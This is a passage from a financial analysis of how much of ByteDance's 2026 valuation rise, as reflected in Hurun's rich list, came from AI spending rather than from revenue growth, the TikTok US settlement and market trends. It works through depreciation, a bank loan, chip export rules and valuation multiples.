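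AI wasn't the only cause of the fall in profit. ByteDance's operating margin dipped only slightly in late 2025, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance’s profit plunges 70% on aggressive AI spending* (2026). Li Liang attributed the dip to slower growth in Douyin's e-commerce and rising investment in new businesses. ByteDance also reorganised TikTok's American business in January 2026, selling 80% of its US data-security operation to a joint venture, which The Standard reported would put pressure on margins too.

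The first-half profit became public on September 15, two weeks after Hurun's snapshot date and almost three months after Hurun valued ByteDance at CNY 3.3 trillion. Hurun's researchers would have used the 2025 results unless someone at the company told them the first-half figure earlier.

### Running costs and depreciation

AI spending reduces profit in two ways, one much slower than the other. Running costs count against profit as soon as the company incurs them. They include the electricity used to answer Doubao's users, researchers' salaries, and failed experiments in developing new models. LatePost estimates that computing for Doubao costs tens of millions of yuan a day, which works out to between $0.5 billion and $2.4 billion per half-year. Pay is another large cost. ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, told staff that the company would keep pay at a leading level in all its major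 markets, according to TMTPost's *ByteDance CEO Says the Company's Primary Focus is Doubao/Dola AI*.

Data centres and chips last for years, so accountants spread their cost over the time the company expects to use them, as a yearly charge called depreciation. If a company pays $10 billion upfront for servers that it expects to last five years, depreciation reduces its profit by $2 billion in each of those years. If it buys another $10 billion of servers every January, depreciation rises from $2 billion in the first year to $4 billion in the second and $10 billion in the fifth. Profit therefore keeps falling for years after spending has stopped growing, unless the servers bring in enough new revenue.

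ByteDance spent about CNY 150 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025). Depreciated over five years, that is CNY 30 billion a year, or about $2.2 billion for the first half of 2026. This would explain a quarter to a third of the $6 billion to $9 billion gap between actual profit and what it would have been had it kept pace with revenue. The five-year period is an assumption, since buildings last longer and chips may become obsolete sooner, and Doubao's computing bill probably includes some of the same depreciation. Still, a large part of the gap must have come from running costs or factors outside AI.

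It also means most of the 2026 spending's effect on profit is still to come. On the same assumption, $30 billion of purchases would cost $6 billion a year in depreciation, and $70 billion would cost $14 billion, a third of ByteDance's 2025 net profit.

### How much ByteDance plans to build

ByteDance's planned capital spending for 2026 rose from CNY 160 billion ($23 billion) in December 2025 to more than CNY 200 billion ($30 billion) by May 9, according to *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026). One of Feng's two sources gave rising memory-chip prices as a reason, so some of the extra money buys no extra computing power. Less than three weeks later, Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was discussing as much as $70 billion. The company has also discussed spending $100 billion in 2027 if business conditions stay good, according to 凤凰网's *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026).

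The jump from $30 billion to $70 billion may partly reflect a wider definition. Bloomberg described $70 billion as more than double the previous year's spending, but it is more than three times the CNY 150 billion (about $21 billion) that the Financial Times reported. Bloomberg may have counted all capital spending and the Financial Times only AI infrastructure. The $70 billion was also the top of a range under discussion, and there is no sign that ByteDance had committed to it. Even $70 billion would be just under a tenth of the $725 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend in 2026.

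None of the reported plans splits spending between China and other countries, though several foreign projects are known. The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* lists a $25 billion project in Thailand and another data centre in Finland for $1.2 billion. The Thai project is nearly as big as the entire CNY 200 billion plan for 2026, so its cost must be spread over several years or shared with other companies. In November, ByteDance was considering a second phase of its data centre at the Brazilian port of Pecém and looking for developers, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly weighs expanding its Brazil data center project* (2026).

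#### Chips

More than half of the original 2026 plan, about CNY 85 billion, was for AI processors, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Plans RMB 160 Billion in Capital Spending for 2026*. These are hard to get because US export controls restrict sales of Nvidia's advanced chips to China. Washington approved exports of one model, the H200, and The Standard's *ByteDance plans to spend 160 b yuan towards AI infrastructure in 2026* said ByteDance was likely to order 20,000 of them at about $20,000 each. That order would cost $400 million, about 3% of the processor budget. Feng reported that in May, Beijing still hadn't allowed Chinese companies to import the H200, and ByteDance was giving Chinese chips a larger share of its budget.

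ByteDance is also designing its own chip for inference, the work of running a finished model to answer users, as 董 noted. Inference is a sensible place to start because more than 200 million people use Doubao each day, so even a small saving on each answer adds up. Dina (2026) reports in *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* that ByteDance is also using inference chips from the American company Qualcomm. Designing its own chip lowers ByteDance's profit immediately, but any savings will come only once the chip is in use.

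### The $29.6 billion loan

Capital spending of $70 billion would exceed even Bloomberg's figure for ByteDance's 2025 profit by $20 billion. Depreciation lowers profit without using cash, so ByteDance has more cash available than its profit, but it would probably still need to borrow. In July 2026, it asked banks for $20 billion. They offered more than $30 billion, and by September 3 ByteDance had settled on $29.6 billion, nearly three times the $10.8 billion it borrowed in 2024. Banks were still confirming their shares of the loan then, and nobody had signed it.

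Citigroup and JPMorgan are coordinating the loan. Banks in the top tier lend at least $1 billion each and banks in the next tier at least $500 million, according to 凤凰网. The loan lasts three years, and ByteDance can extend it to five. ByteDance pays 0.68 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight dollar loans, compared with 0.85 points above it on its previous offshore loan. Each percentage point of interest costs ByteDance about $300 million a year, so interest on the loan will reduce profit much less than depreciation on the equipment the loan could pay for.

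The official purpose is "general corporate purposes", which Dina takes to mean data centres. That guess is reasonable given the spending plans, but the phrase covers almost anything. ByteDance used part of its 2024 loan to replace older debt.

The low rate shows that banks trust ByteDance to repay them, but it is weak evidence of AI's prospects. A bank gets the same interest whether Doubao succeeds or fails, as long as Douyin and TikTok earn enough to cover the payments. The gains and losses from the AI spending go to shareholders, including Zhang.

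### Will the spending pay off?

Optimists can point out that ByteDance is funding a very large expansion from a business that still earns $20 billion in six months. Its revenue also grew slightly faster than in the previous two years. In the same six months, revenue at Kuaishou, a smaller short-video rival, grew only 2.4% and net profit fell 32%, partly because of AI spending, according to The Standard's *Kuaishou's profit down 32pc in H1 as AI investment weighs*. ByteDance's growth gives it more time to wait for a return on its AI spending.

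In July, Zhang told an internal meeting that ByteDance should "sacrifice some short-term gains for long-term goals", according to The Standard's *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation*. He was talking about distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one, usually a competitor's. ByteDance will avoid this even if it falls behind other Chinese companies for a while. His remarks are evidence of what he intends. He has every reason to believe in the plan, but that doesn't show it will work.

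Lower profits don't seem to have deterred outside investors. 董 reported that Caplight's estimate of ByteDance's valuation had reached $630 billion by September, nearly twice the figure in its data at the start of the year. This is weak evidence that investors have accepted lower profits for the sake of AI, because the estimate may predate the news about profit and few ByteDance shares change hands.

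One reason for scepticism is that ByteDance's AI products earn only $4 billion a year. One year's purchases, even under the lower $30 billion plan, would add $6 billion a year in depreciation, not counting electricity or salaries. The comparison is a bit unfair because it leaves out whatever AI adds to advertising revenue on Douyin and TikTok, which outsiders can't measure.

Competition makes it harder for ByteDance to earn a return on its AI spending. Moonshot, Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek have released models that anyone can download. Their coding and agent abilities are close to the best in the world, and they cost much less than the leading American models. ByteDance keeps most of its models closed and sells access through its own cloud, so it has to persuade customers to pay for something they can get elsewhere for little. Zhang Chi, who worked at Seed from 2025 to 2026, said on the Into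 Asia podcast episode *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab* that he thinks the gap between Chinese and American labs is widening.

ByteDance's founder may partly agree. 钛媒体's November commentary reports that he told an internal meeting ByteDance could compete with the world's top AI companies but would not match the most advanced models until 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. It names no source, so the remark needs more caution than the loan or the spending plans. Servers bought in 2026 with a five-year life will have lost three fifths of their book value by 2029. If the remark is accurate and big AI revenue depends on matching the best models, much of the equipment ByteDance is buying now will be near the end of its useful life by the time that revenue arrives.

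ByteDance may not need to match them. Seedance already earns about $2 billion a year because it is among the best at one task, video generation, and Doubao leads in China by a wide margin without the best language model. The case for investing is strongest for video, where customers already pay well above what it costs to serve them. For Doubao and the language models, the case depends mostly on revenue ByteDance doesn't have yet.

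### The US chip rule of November 19

Foreign data centres gave Chinese companies a legal way to use Nvidia chips that they couldn't import. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows that option. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

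ByteDance is exposed to a licence requirement because it has been building and renting so much capacity abroad. How much this affects the company depends largely on how freely US officials grant licences. If they refuse, ByteDance could fill its foreign data centres with Chinese chips or its own, probably at a higher cost for the same amount of computing, or it could build less. Building less would help profit in the short run because ByteDance would have less equipment to depreciate, but it would slow development of the models that investors are paying for. It could also hurt Seedance, which earns half its revenue overseas.

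Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas Nvidia chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That is a rough guide to the possible damage at ByteDance, which should cope better because it has far more money and its own chip project.

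The rule took effect 11 weeks after Hurun's snapshot date, so it can't explain any of Zhang's 43% gain. If investors had expected it, they would have had a reason to pay less for ByteDance. Hurun's 2027 list will be the first to reflect it.

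## How much of the rise could have come from something other than AI?

Factors other than AI could account for anywhere from a tenth of the rise to all of it. ByteDance's revenue growth and the end of the threat to ban TikTok in the United States could together explain the whole rise in Hurun's valuation of the company. But investors were paying less for comparable listed companies that year. If ByteDance would otherwise have followed the same trend, something else has to account for nearly nine tenths of the rise, and AI is the obvious candidate.

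### Growth in the older businesses

ByteDance's revenue grew about 30% in the first half of 2026, and sales of AI products accounted for at most 7% of the increase. Most of the rest came from advertising and shopping, and TikTok contributed far more, relative to its size, than the rest of the company.

The commentator Mr.25 (2026), in *字节，已经是最大的互联网公司* on the business site Huxiu, estimates that revenue growth in China fell below 20% while revenue abroad grew by more than 40%. These are rough deductions from press reports, and they don't quite add up to 30% total growth. Overseas business made up about 30% of revenue in 2025. If its share was the same in the first half of that year and Chinese revenue then grew 20%, overseas revenue must have grown about 53%. That would mean TikTok and ByteDance's other foreign apps supplied a little over half of the $28 billion increase.

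#### Douyin and Hongguo

In July 2026, people in China spent more total time on Douyin than on WeChat for the first time. 巴九灵 took this from a report by the Japanese bank Nomura, which used QuestMobile's data. ByteDance's apps accounted for 40% of the time spent on China's 50 biggest apps, compared with 29.1% for Tencent's.

More viewing time gives ByteDance more room for advertisements, but Douyin's sales growth has slowed. By Mr.25's estimates, the value of goods sold on Douyin grew about 15% in the first half of 2026, down from nearly 30% in 2025. Sales of local services, such as restaurant vouchers, grew about 30%, down from 50%. ByteDance recently lowered its full-year targets for both. Advertising growth is harder to estimate. Mr.25 puts it at 10% to 20% for 2025, based on what was left after estimating the other two businesses.

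The short-drama app Hongguo has grown much faster. By July 2026 it had 168 million daily users, compared with about 155 million for the four big long-video services (Tencent Video, iQiyi, Youku and Mango TV) combined. 巴九灵 gives no source for the Hongguo number, though the likely source seems to be QuestMobile. There is no matching revenue figure, so it isn't possible to estimate what share of the valuation came from Hongguo's growth.

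#### TikTok Shop

钛媒体's November commentary puts TikTok Shop's first-half 2026 sales at $50.3 billion, up 92%, without citing a source. The number is an estimate from *TikTok Shop in the U.S. H1 2026* (2026), which the research firm Momentum Works produced with the data company Tabcut. The growth rate is consistent with the two firms' estimate of $26.2 billion for the first half of 2025, reported by TechNode Global.

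American sales roughly doubled to $11.8 billion, and the United States overtook Indonesia as TikTok Shop's largest market. Card-spending data from another firm, Consumer Edge, also indicate growth. According to EMARKETER's *TikTok Shop’s growth points to a bigger role*, they show TikTok Shop's share of American online retail spending rising from 1.2% to roughly 2% in the year to July.

The level of sales is less certain than their growth. 凤凰网 cites media reports of nearly $100 billion in sales for 2025, which would require about $74 billion in the second half if Momentum Works' first-half figure is right.

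The $50.3 billion is also the value of goods that merchants sold, not ByteDance's revenue. ByteDance earns commission on the sales and charges merchants for advertising. If it kept 10% of sales, a rate assumed here for illustration, the extra $24 billion of goods would have brought in $2.4 billion, less than a tenth of its revenue growth.

Douyin's shopping business is much bigger than TikTok Shop. *Why China’s ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* (Gordon, 2026) cites sales of about CNY 3.5 trillion ($500 billion) in goods a year. Growth of 15% would add about $37 billion of goods every half-year, so Douyin probably added more sales than TikTok Shop did, despite growing more slowly.

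### Splitting the rise into growth and re-rating

A valuation is yearly profit times a multiple, so once you know how much the valuation and the profit changed, you can work out how much the multiple changed. Hurun's valuation rose about 50% in dollars, from an implied $326 billion to $489 billion. First-half profit fell by a single-digit percentage. Taking that as 5%:

1.50 / 0.95 = 1.58

The multiple rose 58%. On this measure, the higher multiple accounts for the entire gain and also offsets the fall in profit. The exact size of that fall hardly matters, since the multiple rose 52% if profit fell 1% and 65% if it fell 9%.

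Revenue gives a very different answer:

1.50 / 1.30 = 1.15

Investors paid only about 15% more for each dollar of revenue, and growth did most of the work. To see how much, start from the $326 billion. Revenue growth at the old multiple adds $98 billion. The higher multiple on the old revenue adds $50 billion. The remaining $15 billion exists only because both went up, and it belongs to neither alone. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which shares out this overlap:

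ln 1.30 / ln 1.50 = 0.262 / 0.405 = 65%

Revenue growth therefore accounts for about two thirds of the rise, or CNY 130 billion of Zhang's CNY 200 billion gain. The same calculation in yuan gives 60%, or CNY 120 billion, because some of the revenue growth in dollars comes from the stronger yuan.

#### Why profit and revenue disagree

ByteDance kept about $23 of every $100 in revenue as profit in the first half of 2025, and $16.70 a year later. Its margin had shrunk by 27%. Putting all three changes together:

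1.30 (revenue) × 0.73 (margin) × 1.58 (profit multiple) = 1.50

The revenue calculation combines the last two numbers into a modest 15% rise, and the profit calculation combines the first two into a small fall. Both are arithmetically correct, and the choice between them depends on whether you expect the spending that reduced the margin to be temporary. An investor who does will value the company on revenue. If lower margins are permanent, ByteDance's extra revenue has so far brought its owners no extra profit, and the higher price needs some other justification.

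Hurun probably hadn't seen first-half profit when it valued ByteDance, so full-year profit for 2025 is probably the better basis for explaining its valuation. That profit was up 27%, so the multiple rose only 18%, much as it did with revenue. The 58% rise in the multiple based on first-half profit is more relevant to what investors were prepared to pay once they knew that profit had stopped growing.

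The result also depends on whose valuation you use. The table repeats the calculation with ByteDance's own buyback price and with Hurun's Global Unicorn Index, assuming the index's 60% rise is measured in dollars.

| Rise in valuation | Change in revenue multiple | Change in multiple of first-half profit | Change in multiple of full-year profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% (buyback) | −8% | +26% | −6% |
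| 50% (China Rich List) | +15% | +58% | +18% |
| 60% (Global Unicorn Index) | +23% | +68% | +26% |

At ByteDance's own price there was no re-rating by revenue or full-year profit. The company's valuation grew more slowly than its business did.

This calculation counts all revenue growth as non-AI, although some of it came from AI. Excluding AI products would lower revenue growth from 30% to about 28%, and AI also improves advertising by an amount outsiders can't measure. The calculation also assumes a company growing 30% a year would normally keep its valuation multiple, which was not true of listed companies in 2026.

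### The settlement over TikTok in the United States

Until January 2026, ByteDance risked losing TikTok's American business altogether. A 2024 law required it to sell the business or face a ban. ByteDance briefly took TikTok offline when the deadline passed in January 2025, and brought it back after Donald Trump promised more time. On September 25, 2025, Trump signed an executive order approving a deal. ByteDance and the buyers signed binding agreements that December, according to Fortune (2025), and completed the deal in late January 2026.

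Every step from the executive order onwards falls between Hurun's two snapshot dates. When Hurun valued ByteDance for the 2025 list, the company might still have been forced out of its most lucrative foreign market. It had settled the matter by the 2026 snapshot.

#### What ByteDance gave up and kept

The deal created a joint venture to store American users' data, moderate content and retrain the recommendation algorithm on American data. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX own 15% each. ByteDance is the largest single shareholder, with 19.9%, according to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors, including a company linked to the investment firm General Atlantic, hold another 30.1%. A month later, General Atlantic valued its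 own ByteDance shares at a price that implied the whole company was worth $550 billion.

ByteDance kept the parts of TikTok's American business that make most of the money. Yicai's *TikTok Sets Up US JV With China's ByteDance Owning Largest Single Stake* reported that ByteDance's wholly owned American companies still run e-commerce, advertising and marketing, the platform's main sources of revenue. ByteDance also still owns the algorithm. NDTV's *ByteDance To Get 50% Profit From US TikTok Under Trump Deal* (2025) reported that it would collect a licence fee for the algorithm on top of its share of the joint venture's profit, leaving it with about half of the American profit overall. NDTV's report relied on unnamed people and came out before the deal closed, but the Financial Times heard much the same. One ByteDance investor told the Financial Times it was "a perfect deal", according to China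 Economic Review's *ByteDance set for outsized share of US profits under TikTok deal*.

The White House valued the new venture at $14 billion, which is much less surprising for a company that mainly looks after data and moderation than for the whole American business. In September, a banker quoted by Fortune (2025) said the valuation looked like "daylight robbery". It was about 1.4 times the American business's yearly sales, when Meta traded at around 10 times its own. Comparing these multiples makes sense only if ByteDance was selling the whole business.

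#### What the settlement did to the price

Bloomberg's billionaires index had cut 25% from ByteDance's valuation since March 2024 because of the threatened ban. On June 2, 2026 it reduced the cut to 10%, giving the completed sale and new valuations from institutional investors as its reasons, according to a Bloomberg report in The National (2026). The smaller discount alone raises the value of Zhang's shares by a fifth:

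0.90 / 0.75 = 1.20

Zhang's fortune on Bloomberg's index rose by more than $24 billion in one day, to $92.8 billion. If it consisted entirely of ByteDance shares, nearly $14 billion of the gain, or more than half, came from the change in Bloomberg's discount for political risk. The rest came from higher valuations by investors such as BlackRock and Fidelity.

The analysts in the same report disagreed about the cause. Ke Yan of DZT Research said that "removing the US overhang unlocked the re-rating of the remaining ByteDance entity". Amy Lin of Capital Securities credited the company's fundamentals and apps such as Doubao, and expected the American changes to do little harm.

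If the settlement also raised Hurun's valuation by 20%, none of the 50% rise is left to attribute to AI. Revenue growth of 30% and a 20% gain from the settlement compound to 56%, which is more than the whole rise.

A 20% effect is probably too high, though. Conservative estimates put TikTok's American revenue at a little over $10 billion a year, about 5% of ByteDance's total in 2025. Even if the true figure is twice that, a ban would have cost the company a tenth of its revenue. Investors could reasonably have feared wider damage, such as bans in other countries, but ByteDance also gave up roughly half of its American profit to end the dispute. And Hurun isn't known to have applied a discount for the risk of a ban. If the effect was 5%, a rise of about 10% would still be unexplained after accounting for revenue growth.

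The timing also doesn't show whether the TikTok deal or AI raised ByteDance's valuation. Capital Today won its auction for ByteDance shares at a $480 billion valuation in November 2025, when Trump had approved the deal but nobody had signed it. The bidders may have expected the deal to go through, or they may have been thinking about Doubao.

### Did technology shares rise generally?

Shares in AI companies rose, but shares in most of the big internet companies closest to ByteDance did not. A general rise in technology shares is therefore a poor explanation for Zhang's gain.

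Hurun values ByteDance at about 12 times its annualized first-half profit ($489 billion divided by $40 billion). The table compares this multiple with those of Tencent and Meta. Tencent's value is Hurun's CNY 3.2 trillion, converted at the same exchange rate as ByteDance's. Meta's is the $1.7 trillion that 董 gave in mid-September, about two weeks after the snapshot date.

| Company | Valuation | First-half revenue, doubled | Revenue multiple | Profit multiple |
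| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ByteDance | $489 billion | $240 billion | 2.0 | 12 |
| Tencent | $474 billion | $118 billion | 4.0 | 14 |
| Meta | $1.7 trillion | $234 billion | 7.3 | – |

ByteDance looks cheap compared with Meta and Tencent. Meta has almost the same revenue and the same 30% growth, but its valuation is three and a half times as high. Tencent's valuation is closer to ByteDance's because Tencent keeps 28% of its revenue as profit, so it earns nearly as much as ByteDance from half the sales. Some discount is normal for shares that are hard to sell, but these multiples don't suggest that Hurun's valuation includes a large premium for AI.

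When a company's profit is thin, its profit multiple reflects the low profit more than what investors think of the business. Alibaba, for example, earned only $5.3 billion on revenue of $75.3 billion in six months, according to Mr.25. At ByteDance's multiple of 12, it would be worth about $130 billion, less than a year's revenue.

#### Tencent as a check

Tencent also has AI products, including the assistant Yuanbao and the office agent WorkBuddy. Yet Pony Ma's fortune fell by CNY 119 billion, or 26%, as share valuations in Hong Kong dropped. If Ma's fortune followed Tencent's shares and the company's revenue grew about 10%, investors were paying roughly a third less for each yuan of revenue than a year before:

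0.744 / 1.10 = 0.68

Other Chinese internet fortunes shrank. Huang Zheng, founder of the shopping company Pinduoduo, lost CNY 112 billion. In the United States, Meta's revenue multiple fell from around 10 in September 2025 to 7.3 a year later, though this comparison is rough because the two figures may be based on different definitions of yearly sales. Meta is a useful comparison because its revenue grew as fast as ByteDance's, yet its valuation doesn't seem to have risen.

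So neither a rising market nor having an AI assistant was enough to lift an internet company's valuation in 2026. Investors did reward companies they saw mainly as AI businesses. For example, the fortune of Yang Zhilin, who founded the model developer Moonshot, grew 544%. If investors came to see ByteDance as mainly an AI business rather than an internet company with an AI assistant, that would fit Hoogewerf's account well.

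But the comparison with Tencent doesn't establish that AI set ByteDance apart. ByteDance was growing about three times as fast, and it had just escaped an American ban that Tencent never faced. Douyin also competes with Tencent's apps for people's time. Mr.25 mentions an old joke that ByteDance, though unlisted, is the biggest short seller of Hong Kong's main technology index. The same thing, possibly short video, may have caused part of both Tencent's fall and ByteDance's rise.

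Hurun's figure for ByteDance could also have missed a fall in the market during the summer, because the company's shares don't trade daily as Tencent's do.

### The best case for Hurun

Falling profit is consistent with Hoogewerf's explanation. In a bet on AI, a company's profit drops because it spends heavily on something that doesn't make money yet, and investors still raise its valuation because they expect to earn the money back later. If profit had risen 50% along with the valuation, profit growth would have been enough to explain the increase without AI.

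The fall in other companies' multiples makes his case stronger. Suppose that, without AI, investors would have treated ByteDance as they treated Tencent and paid a third less for each dollar of revenue. Its 30% growth would not have been enough to make up for that:

$326 billion × 1.30 × (0.744 / 1.10) = about $287 billion

Counting the TikTok settlement at its full 20% brings the valuation to $344 billion. Hurun's figure is $145 billion higher, and that gap is 89% of the whole rise, a fair match for "almost all".

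The assumption about Tencent is the weakest part of this estimate. If ByteDance had kept its old revenue multiple without AI, growth and the settlement would have raised its valuation to $509 billion, above Hurun's figure, and AI would have contributed nothing to the gain. AI's share could therefore be anywhere from zero to nine tenths, depending mostly on how ByteDance's multiple would have changed without AI, which nobody can observe.

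Even in the favourable version, the $145 billion is only what remains after subtracting two other causes, so it would include anything else that raised the estimate. Examples include bidders competing for scarce shares, or Hurun catching up after a 2025 valuation well below those used by several large funds.
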